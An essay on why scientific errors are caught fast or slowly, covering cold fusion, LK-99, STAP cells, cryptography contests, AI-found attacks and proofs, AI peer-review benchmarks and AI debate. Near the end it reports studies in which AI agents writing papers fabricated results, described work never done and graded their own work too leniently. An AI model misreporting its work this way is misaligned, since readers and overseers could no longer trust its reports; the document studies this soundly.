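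Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher, defended scientists' resistance to new theories even though his own had met with it. Around 1914 he proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber rejected it because it clashed with the ideas of the time about the forces between atoms, and it took decades to win acceptance. In a 1963 article in *Science*, Polanyi argued that journals must reject claims that seem implausible by current standards, or nonsense would swamp them. He thought this policy was justified even though journals would sometimes reject a good theory.

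Lakatos's test gives the right answer for three of the four cases, at least with hindsight. Drift led to a correct new prediction about magnetic stripes, while the defenders of Weber's waves and of the depression genes mostly explained failures after they happened. The test would have been less help with ulcers. By the 1940s the bacterial theory had a poor record, and a scientist who followed Lakatos could reasonably have abandoned it. But Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, judge that it was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, because its supporters could have answered each main objection with methods available at the time, including a better stain.

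The number of stubborn scientists, and what they are stubborn about, seems to matter more than stubbornness itself. A few geologists kept defending continental drift through the 1930s, and Hess could take up Holmes's idea thirty years later. Nobody did this for ulcer bacteria, so Warren had to rediscover them by chance. A handful of dissenters does a field very little harm, and the desire for credit should encourage some scientists to take the neglected side, as Kitcher suggested. Stubbornness does more harm when the majority won't give up a wrong idea, as with the depression genes. Judging by famous cases is risky, because people remember Wegener but forget most of the proposals that deserved to fail. Physicists were right, for example, to reject Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves.

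The harm caused by a delay also depends on who needs the answer. Geologists' reluctance to accept continental drift did little harm outside geology, but surgeons kept cutting nerves in ulcer patients whom antibiotics might have cured.

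## Why are some mistakes caught within weeks?

Geologists took some forty years to accept that continents move, and psychiatric researchers took sixteen to give up their favourite depression genes. Other mistakes barely last a season. Four famous claims since 1989 collapsed within months of their announcement:

| Claim | Announced | Deciding check | Time taken | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion | 23 March 1989 | 1 May 1989: a Caltech team finds neither heat nor neutrons and explains how others went wrong | 39 days | 2 November 1989: US government panel unpersuaded |
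| Faster-than-light neutrinos | 23 September 2011 | 23 February 2012: the team itself reports a loose cable | 5 months | 8 June 2012: four experiments find no excess speed |
| STAP stem cells | 29 January 2014 | 1 April 2014: the lead author's institute finds manipulated images | 9 weeks | 2 July 2014: *Nature* retracts both papers |
| LK-99, a room-temperature superconductor | 22 July 2023 | 8 August 2023: an impurity produces the same electrical signal | 17 days | 14 August 2023: pure crystals turn out to be insulators |

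### Cold fusion

Nuclear fusion powers the sun, and physicists have spent decades trying to reproduce it in huge, very hot machines. The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had done it in a small jar at room temperature. They passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, into a palladium rod. They said this produced heat at four times the rate they supplied power.

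The University of Utah hurried its announcement for fear of losing priority. Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was doing similar work, and the two groups had agreed to mail their papers to *Nature* together on 24 March, according to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*. Utah held its press conference the day before.

Chemists and physicists around the world immediately tried to repeat Fleischmann and Pons's experiment. The apparatus was simple enough for a freshman laboratory, but the two had released so few details that some researchers worked out the size of the jar from newspaper photographs. *Quest for Fusion* (Engineering & Science, 1989) recounts how a couple of junior researchers at Caltech started their attempt for fun and how the work ended up occupying a nuclear physics facility for months.

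The first reports of cold fusion were mostly encouraging, and misleading. Groups at Texas A&M and Stanford measured extra heat. A team at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, which fusion should produce, but withdrew the claim after finding that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. According to *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?* by the Caltech physicist David Goodstein (1994), the early news was one-sided because scientists who seemed to succeed held press conferences, while most of those who failed dropped the matter quietly. This was a form of publication bias, and it appeared within a month without any journals being involved.

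Three of Goodstein's colleagues, Nathan Lewis, Charles Barnes and Steven Koonin, repeated the cold fusion experiments, found nothing, and then looked for the errors that had misled everyone else. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* describes several. Failing to stir the liquid, or putting the thermometer in the wrong place, would make an experimenter measure heat that wasn't there. Fleischmann and Pons had also based their best figures on an assumed voltage that Lewis thought was about six times too low. The missing neutrons were just as damaging. Fusion on the claimed scale should have released about a billion times as many as Fleischmann and Pons reported, enough to kill them both, as a nuclear physicist had told Goodstein on the evening of the press conference.

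The three presented their case on 1 May at a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore. Anderson, in *The Tempest In A Test Tube*, counted 1,400 scientists in the audience. A week later Fleischmann and Pons said they no longer trusted their neutron measurements, though they stood by their heat measurements.

Each test cost little, but a panel appointed by the US Department of Energy put the worldwide total at about 40 million dollars. Pons had told Congress that he and Fleischmann spent 100,000 dollars of their own money on the original work. The follow-up therefore cost about 400 times as much, an expense few findings could justify.

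Research on cold fusion also continued. Even its supporters admitted that the heat came and went unpredictably, so, like Joseph Weber with his gravitational waves, they could blame any failed test on the tester. In December 1993, 250 scientists attended the field's fourth international conference, where they heard that Japan's trade ministry had committed 30 million dollars to the work. Goodstein did not believe in cold fusion, but he noticed that nobody was checking it any more. Mainstream physicists had settled the question quickly and then stopped listening, and the remaining researchers avoided criticising each other because they felt under siege. The experiments therefore lacked the "accomplished rivals intent on proving them wrong" that he thought they needed.

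### A loose cable and an acid bath

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unaffected, had travelled 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy and arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Einstein's theory of relativity rules this out. The physicists had spent months looking for a mistake and announced the result partly to get help finding one.

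Only a handful of laboratories could time neutrinos this way, so most rivals could only challenge the claim with calculations. Within a week, the theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos moving that fast would lose much of their energy on the way. ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment at Gran Sasso, looked for the loss and found none. In November OPERA repeated its measurement with shorter pulses and got the same answer, because the fault was still in the equipment. That winter the team found the fault, a badly connected fibre-optic cable that had delayed a timing signal and made the neutrinos seem to arrive early. In March 2012 ICARUS timed neutrinos itself and found that they travelled at the speed of light. Two of OPERA's leaders resigned soon afterwards.

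The stem-cell claim was far easier for others to test. In January 2014 Haruko Obokata, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and colleagues reported in two *Nature* papers that a short bath in weak acid, a method they called STAP, could turn ordinary mouse cells into stem cells able to grow into any tissue. Stem-cell laboratories everywhere already had the mice and acid needed to try it. By mid-February *Nature*'s news staff had heard from ten prominent stem-cell scientists who had tried the method, none successfully.

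Meanwhile, readers on blogs and PubPeer had noticed that some of the pictures looked spliced or reused. RIKEN began an inquiry that month, a co-author called for retraction in March, and on 1 April the investigators found Obokata guilty of misconduct, which she denied. Genetic tests later indicated that the supposed STAP cells were ordinary embryonic stem cells. The retractions came 154 days after publication, about a quarter of the median delay for retracted papers but still several times as long as the public criticism took to appear.

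### LK-99 and its high-pressure cousin

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance. Known superconductors need extreme cold, enormous pressure or both, so one that worked in an ordinary room would be very valuable. In July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues, most of them linked to a start-up in Seoul, posted two preprints claiming that their compound LK-99 superconducted at room temperature and ordinary pressure. They published the recipe, which called for common chemicals and a furnace.

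Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023), in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*, reported about a week later that a sample made in New Delhi to the same recipe did not superconduct. That didn't settle much, since batches differed and the Koreans might have made a better one. An explanation of what the Koreans had seen ended the argument. The science journalist Dan Garisto described the steps in *Nature*. The Seoul team had a video of a sample half-floating above a magnet, and on 7 August researchers at Peking University showed that ordinary magnetism makes their own samples do the same. Derrick VanGennep, a former physicist working in finance, got the same effect with graphite that had iron filings glued to it.

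The other evidence was a sudden fall in electrical resistance at 104.8 °C. Prashant Jain, a chemist in Illinois who studies copper sulfide, recognised the temperature. Copper sulfide changes its structure at that temperature, and the LK-99 recipe produces it as a by-product. On 8 August Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S*, reported that the resistivity of copper sulfide alone falls about 2,000-fold at around that temperature, without reaching zero. Their LK-99 sample with a lot of copper sulfide showed a similar drop. Six days later a Max Planck team in Stuttgart reported pure LK-99 crystals, which were purple and hardly conducted electricity.

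The haste worried some physicists, who repeated the work more carefully. In *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023) reproduced the electrical and magnetic oddities in samples containing copper sulfide and found none in a sample without it. The quick verdict that LK-99 is not a superconductor held up. They also note that many theoretical calculations had favored superconductivity, so nearly all the correction came from experiments.

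An earlier superconductivity claim was harder to test than LK-99 because it required extreme pressure. In October 2020, Ranga Dias's laboratory at the University of Rochester reported a superconductor that worked at 15 °C, but only at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. The potential rewards and the competitors were similar to those for LK-99, but few of the competitors could perform the test. Critics had to examine the published data and how the group had processed it, and *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022, 23 months after publishing it.

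Fleischmann and Pons, OPERA, Obokata and the Seoul group had all recorded something real: a high temperature reading, an early signal, living stem cells, a drop in resistance. Critics who fail to see the effect can be told they did the experiment badly, but there is very little to argue about once they can produce it themselves from an unstirred jar or a pinch of copper sulfide.

### An Alzheimer's paper that lasted eighteen years

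In March 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that they had found a protein cluster, which they named Aβ*56, in the brains of forgetful mice, and that injecting it into healthy rats impaired their memory. The finding supported the theory that proteins of this family cause Alzheimer's disease, although that theory is older and has other evidence. Scientists cited the paper more than 2,000 times.

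The stakes were high and many laboratories were trying to understand Alzheimer's, but the finding was hard to test. A test required genetically altered mice, months of waiting for them to age, and great skill in separating clusters that form and fall apart in the test tube. A laboratory that failed to find the Aβ*56 cluster couldn't tell whether the cluster was missing or its own method was poor. Dennis Selkoe's group at Harvard reported in 2008 that it could not find the cluster in human tissue, but the original paper's reputation survived.

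The challenge that led to the paper's retraction began outside the competition for credit. In 2021 a lawyer for investors who were betting against a drug company paid Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, $18,000 to examine images in the research behind its Alzheimer's drug. Schrag then found suspicious images in Lesné's papers, which were unrelated to the drug. The journalist Charles Piller reported the findings in *Science* in July 2022, more than sixteen years after the paper was published. *Nature* retracted it in June 2024. All the authors except Lesné agreed to the retraction, but Ashe still defended the main conclusion.

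The images had been public since 2006. Once someone thought to examine them, checking them took far less time than a new experiment with ageing mice would have, but the journal still took 23 months to act.

### Chemists who had to make it work

Paul von Hippel, in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, asks why chemists a century ago were better at correcting mistakes than psychologists are now. His main example begins in 1900, when the eminent German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald announced that he had made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Ammonia was needed to make artificial fertiliser and explosives, and Ostwald offered the process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks.

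BASF asked a newly hired chemist, Carl Bosch, to repeat Ostwald's experiment, and he got a few drops of ammonia before the process stopped. Bosch eventually found that some of the iron Ostwald had used to speed up the reaction was contaminated with a compound containing nitrogen. The ammonia came from that compound and stopped forming when the compound ran out. Ostwald complained that BASF had entrusted the task to a "know-nothing chemist", but he couldn't make the process work at BASF either, and he withdrew his patent application. Nine years later, Fritz Haber solved the problem. Bosch repeated Haber's experiment successfully and developed it for industrial production.

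Von Hippel gives two reasons for the quick correction. BASF needed ammonia, which it could not get by deferring to Ostwald. Chemists also have to state the temperature, pressure and catalyst, so if two of them follow the same instructions and get different results, one has made a mistake. Psychologists and economists can usually attribute a failed replication to some difference in people or circumstances.

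Von Hippel admits that chemistry does not always catch mistakes quickly, and he gives Haber as a counterexample. After the First World War, Haber tried to pay Germany's reparations with gold extracted from the sea. An article from 1878 had put the gold at 65 micrograms per litre, enough for one of Haber's methods to turn a profit. His backers fitted out a laboratory on an ocean liner, and in 1923 he found that seawater held less than a ten-thousandth of that amount. The 1878 figure had not seriously misled anyone until a project depended on it, and Haber left checking it until last.

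Practical use only partly explains why some mistakes are caught quickly. Medical science has a great deal of practical use, but a reader of von Hippel's essay pointed out that it has been notoriously slow to correct itself. Part of the difference is that BASF could see within days whether there was ammonia in the flask, while a doctor who gives a useless drug sees some patients recover anyway.

### Contests in breaking codes

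Cryptographers, who design the methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them, have gone furthest in using organised competition to find errors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses many of its encryption standards by public contest. In 2016 it invited designs that would stay secure against quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use.

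Each team has to publish a full description of its design, working code, and an estimate of how much computing an attacker would need to defeat it. Then everyone may attack everyone else's design, and most attackers announce their results on a public mailing list. At the end of each round, NIST's staff weigh the attacks along with each design's speed and size, and drop some of the designs. They accepted 69 designs into the first round, kept 26 for the second and 15 for the third, and picked the first four winners in July 2022.

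Breaking a rival's scheme earns a publication and may eliminate a competitor. In 2019 Jintai Ding, a designer of the signature scheme Rainbow, published an attack with colleagues on a rival candidate called LUOV, which did not make the third round. Ward Beullens, one of LUOV's designers, then broke the smallest version of Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop, when Rainbow was already a finalist.

The contest changes most of what a researcher weighs when deciding whether to check someone else's work. Recovering a secret key proves that an attack works, so the checker doesn't have to persuade an editor, and the chance of acceptance is close to one. The credit is large, and retaliation is rare because everyone who enters has invited attacks. The contest can't much change the labour of looking or the chance of finding a mistake.

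SIKE, a scheme that entered NIST's contest in 2017, relied on a design first published in 2011. In July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round for further study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, posted an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on one ordinary processor. The attack used a theorem in pure mathematics that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Other groups improved the attack within weeks, and SIKE's designers accepted that the scheme was insecure. Any cryptographer could have read the theorem in the eleven years after the design was published, but few people knew both cryptography and this area of mathematics well enough to connect them.

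HAWK, whose designers include Léo Ducas of Leiden University, survived two years and two rounds of expert review in a second NIST contest for digital signatures, which prove that a message is genuine. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, from the AI company Anthropic, reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly 100,000 dollars. The one researcher supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

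The attack cut the estimated number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, and short keys were much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com (September 2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

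Specialists knew from an earlier proof that a certain hidden symmetry would help an attacker, but not whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find. The rivals had a motive to look for one, and they had HAWK's description and code, but they missed it. Even in the AI system, one of two cooperating copies of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible before the other made it work.

A result is easier to check when people can run it. Anyone can run the attack on the smallest version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. In the same project, the model also improved the best known attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method. That attack would take far too much computing to run, so people have to check the reasoning. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

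### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians face the AES problem all the time, since most proofs can't be checked by running them. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow says that mathematics has no replication crisis but does have long, specialised proofs and few qualified referees willing to check them carefully. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the same blog, he admits that he gave up on fully understanding several celebrated results in his own field and trusted that others had read them.

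A proof assistant such as Lean removes much of the need for trust in checking a proof. Someone rewrites the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. This is an outcome check, like seeing whether a device works.

It had a spectacular use in October 2026. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver gets a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it, and has to say whether any assignment satisfies them all. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so that each extra variable multiplies the work by a constant factor. On 26 October OpenAI announced a method, found by its AI, that takes about

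2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, up to a constant in the exponent and some smaller factors. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c will do, and the hypothesis is false. OpenAI published a Lean proof as well.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that by 28 October Anthropic had released its own paper, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Fortnow had not checked the proof but thought it safe to call the hypothesis "toast". OpenAI arranged for three theorists, including the two who had proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study the result.

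Running the method could not have settled the question. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the method only tries every possibility until the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or conditions, far more than any computer could store. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement typed into it, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. Szeider found on 27 October that the statement did, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

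Translating a proof into Lean is sometimes the hard part. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a known proof whose difficult argument went into Lean fairly easily with an AI's help, but a step so obvious that he had left it out of his written version was very complicated to formalise.

Checking the new proof took two days, but the false hypothesis had stood for 27 years. Researchers had always treated it as an unproved assumption, so nobody had made a mistake and the cleanup was unusually simple. Theorists had written their results in the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this problem is hard", so readers can see at once which results have lost their support. Hardly any other field shows so clearly which results depend on a doubtful claim. Fortnow adds that the problems may still be hard for other reasons.

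### Scoring the cases

Six conditions recur in these cases: a cheap test, available materials, a clear pass-or-fail result, high stakes, many able rivals, and no need for critics to get anyone's permission. The scores below are judgements, and a few could reasonably be different.

| Case | Cheap test | Materials available | Clear pass or fail | High stakes | Many able rivals | No gatekeeper | Time to deciding check |
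|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LK-99 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 17 days |
| Cold fusion | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 39 days |
| STAP cells | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | 9 weeks |
| Ostwald's ammonia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Months |
| Fast neutrinos | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 5 months |
| High-pressure superconductor | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | 23 months |
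| HAWK | Once found | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Over 2 years |
| SIKE | Once found | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Nearly 5 years |
| Lesné's Alzheimer's paper | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | 16 years |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Once found | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 27 years |
| Gold in seawater | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 45 years |

Among the laboratory claims, most of those corrected fastest were ones that many people could test cheaply. A lack of rivals slowed correction less than one might expect when the people holding the claim badly needed to know whether it was true, as BASF and OPERA's own physicists did.

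The two cryptographic schemes and the hypothesis score well nearly everywhere, but their mistakes still took years to catch because they were hard to find, though easy to confirm. Researchers testing LK-99 knew what to do from the start because the preprints contained a recipe and a prediction. Researchers trying to break SIKE had no recipe, and their years of failure looked like evidence that it was secure. Competition therefore catches mistakes quickly when rivals can see from a claim where to look. Otherwise, they may search in the wrong places for a long time, and their failure makes everybody more confident in the mistaken claim.

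Nearly every row has a "yes" under high stakes, so we can't use the table to judge how much stakes matter. The rows are so alike because these cases are famous. People remember cold fusion because it promised unlimited energy and was discredited in public. The Surgisphere paper, which *The Lancet* retracted within weeks, also concerned a question of worldwide interest. An equally wrong paper about a minor alloy would get no press conference, nobody would race to repeat it, and it wouldn't appear in a table like this one. Mistakes that nobody has caught can't appear in it at all.

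Choosing the conditions after seeing the outcomes weakens the evidence further, because a pattern is easy to find with six conditions and eleven cases. A proper test would be to score a random sample of new claims against the conditions on the day of publication, then see which ones get corrected. Nobody seems to have done this. Most ordinary papers would probably score badly, since outsiders usually can't get the original data and few papers receive a published critique.

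## Can AI systems catch mistakes in papers and in each other's work?

Looking for mistakes in a paper can take a scientist weeks, but AI systems can now do it very cheaply. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested eleven AI set-ups on them. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors for 30 cents a paper, or about four cents per error found.

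A tester who deliberately plants errors in a paper knows what there is to find, and can measure a checker's detection rate, which is the share of those errors it finds. This doesn't measure precision, the share of the checker's complaints that are right. A checker that objected to every sentence would find every error but be useless. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and most of them matched no planted error. Litvak did not check whether these unmatched comments were wrong or pointed to real flaws in the original papers.

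### Mistakes in published papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured both detection and precision. They used one copy of GPT-5 to search papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated table entries, and a second to remove false alarms. They ran this checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues, published since 2018. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and found none in only 19 papers. In 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, it flagged at least one mistake that could change some results or mislead readers.

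The researchers then checked 316 flags from 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The checker also found 60% of 90 errors that they had planted in copies of five of their own papers. These figures imply that a typical paper contains about 6.5 real mistakes (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60). The estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor.

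At NeurIPS, one of the three venues, the number of mistakes flagged per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The same method covered every year, as in Elisabeth Bik's survey of duplicated images, so closer scrutiny can't explain the rise. Longer papers might explain part of it, but the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages.

### Why detection rates vary so much

Detection rates in other tests have ranged from 12% to 90%, partly because the tests planted different kinds of errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models rewrite passages of machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held, and filtered out the rewrites that were too easy to spot. An error counted as caught only if one of the checker's ten best guesses contained the altered text. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested whether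 two older models with freely available weights could find contradictions between different parts of a manuscript.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve AI reviewers on 30 recent papers with planted errors. The errors were of four types, each in a subtle, a clear and a blatant version. One of the reviewers was the team's own system, Skepthical, which must download the cited papers, run algebra software and execute code to test what it flags. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) uses real errors that had led to corrections or retractions in mathematics and computer science. The team's tool splits a paper into segments and uses more computing on the harder ones.

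| Study | Errors to find | System | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | 145 planted, machine learning | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | 12%, or 22% when told to cross-check |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted, machine learning | GPT-5 (best of five) | 39% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted, AI papers | GPT-5 checker | 60% |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | GPT-5.5 (best of eleven) | 71% |
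| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | Skepthical (best of twelve) | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | GPT-5.5 (best of eleven) | 81% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, mathematics and computer science | Google's Paper Assistant Tool | 90% |

Newer models do better, but instructions also matter a lot. When Zubeldia and colleagues simply asked for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With 978 lines of instructions, Gemini found 37%, while GPT-5.5's result barely changed. In the Google test, the same Gemini model found 55% of the errors with a single request. Those errors were all in equations and proofs, and journals or authors had considered them serious enough to correct. Some of the corrections may also have been in Gemini's training data.

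### What the checkers miss

Models catch some types of error far more often than others. In Alharbi's audit, Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a result described as significant with a p-value of 0.08. Neither Pixtral-Large nor the other model detected any of the sentences that reversed a trend shown in the tables. About half of the reviews the models wrote without seeing any figures described the figures anyway.

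Missing information is harder to notice than wrong information. Together, the systems Litvak tested found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and participant exclusions. No system flagged the omission, although a careful referee would want to know whether any measures had gone unreported.

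AI checkers also don't always use the tools they have. Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, could download the papers a manuscript cited, but it never did in the astrophysics test. With detailed instructions, it found 27% of the citation errors, while Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 47%. In machine learning, Claude Code found 60% and Skepthical 53%, apparently because the models' training already covered that literature well.

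In the Zubeldia study, a panel of AI judges and automatic checks rated fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints about copies without planted errors as clearly false. The rate was higher for complaints about mathematics. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Weaker models can be much less reliable. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to find "clear errors" in almost every article it read. A spot check of such claims found that some were wrong and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

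All these tests cover only mistakes that a reader could find in the text. They leave out false positives that arose by chance and skillfully faked data. An AI reviewer could therefore approve many of the social science papers that failed to replicate.

### Checking mathematics

Mathematics suits AI checkers better because the whole argument is on the page. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez describes running a few dozen published papers through AI. It flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez and a former student, who had noticed it a few months earlier. For others, the AI gave counterexamples to published theorems. Five cases are too few to establish how often the AI is right when it flags a mistake, and Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes it missed.

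Even leading journals print theorems that are false as stated. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how mathematicians translated statements from 50 papers into a formal language and had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compare the translations with the originals. The models found that seven papers had left out an assumption the theorem needs, though most of the omissions were trivial. They also found mistakes in the translations of 11 other papers.

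AI checkers also find mistakes in proofs written by AI. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors an AI judge flagged in such proofs. For the other three, the judge wrongly called the proof incomplete because it left out a case that a well-known human proof includes but the statement being proved does not require. The AI prover then repaired all 26 confirmed errors.

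*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after the revisions.

OSVerify also found an error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had already checked the draft in twelve separate rounds and found nothing. If each round had an independent 70% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it about once in two million times. The rounds were clearly not independent, and the systems probably shared a blind spot. Litvak likewise found no additional errors by running the same model three times, but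 found many by combining different models.

### Papers written by AI

AI systems now write papers as well as check them. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested nine AI agents on writing follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, mostly in physics, chemistry and computing. For each paper, a scientist who had worked on it chose the follow-up's direction and set the conditions a good one would have to meet. GPT-6 Astra then graded the 135 resulting papers, along with their code and logs, against checklists the scientists had edited.

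None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covered fabricated or unverifiable claims. Most often, the failing papers described work that the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. One failed item was enough to fail the check. The judge was the same model as the most successful author, so it may have favoured its own papers.

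Reviewers found the agents too lenient in 58 of 64 assessments of their own work, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). The agents took about 1,943 hours to produce the papers, and the judge graded them in 63 hours. But the judge had every log, whereas readers of a published paper often can't get the data.

*ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that write and check papers. For that study, people audited five finished papers, most of them written by AI. The numbers were almost always right. The other errors were mostly claims about a wider range of methods or settings than the paper had tested, and ScientistCrew's own AI auditor had approved them. On two tasks attempted by both the team and a single agent, the team made as many errors per paper as the single agent and produced about ninety times as much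 text. Five papers is a very small sample, but the result is plausible because checking a number against a log is easier than judging how far a finding generalises.

### Does cheap detection speed up correction?

Authors can correct a mistake immediately if they find it before publishing. Google's Paper Assistant Tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers for authors preparing submissions to two computer science conferences. In a survey, 35% of 733 authors at ICML, a machine-learning conference, said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. At STOC, a theory conference, 12% of 124 authors said the same. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer, and only 56% to 65% of respondents called its comments mostly or entirely factual.

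Authors can also use AI to correct their older work. In *Representations of p-adic reductive groups*, the mathematician David Renard (2026) explains that he had Gemini and Claude proofread his book. They found a long list of misprints and some mathematical errors, and he posted a corrected English version online.

There is little sign that journals respond faster when someone else detects the error. AI writing tools often cite papers that don't exist, an error that is very easy to confirm. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of biomedical papers with such a reference rose tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. R&D World describes an analysis that found 2,810 papers with fabricated references, including 79 systematic reviews. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of them, and none because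 of the references. Many of these papers may be recent, so journals could still retract or correct more of them.

AI checkers may even slow down adjudicators, such as editors, by generating more complaints for them to handle. Suppose 2% of papers have an error that overturns the main result, and an AI checker catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of sound papers. In 1,000 papers, it would flag 16 flawed papers and 49 sound ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong. An editor who had to spend months investigating each one, as journals often do now, would be better off without the checker.

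Editors can handle a complaint much more easily if it includes something they can test. Castillo-Ramirez points out that confirming that a lemma fails when n = 2 takes a few minutes, while certifying a whole proof could take weeks. But he observes that journals rarely publish corrections, and that experts know of many mistakes nobody has written down. He would like each paper to have a public record of reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them.

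### The idea of AI debate

An adjudicator may also know less than the AI system whose work they are judging. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate for this situation. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side gains exactly what the other loses. Training rewards each system for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, summarise the hope that an AI will tell the truth if it knows its opponent can catch a lie and refute it convincingly.

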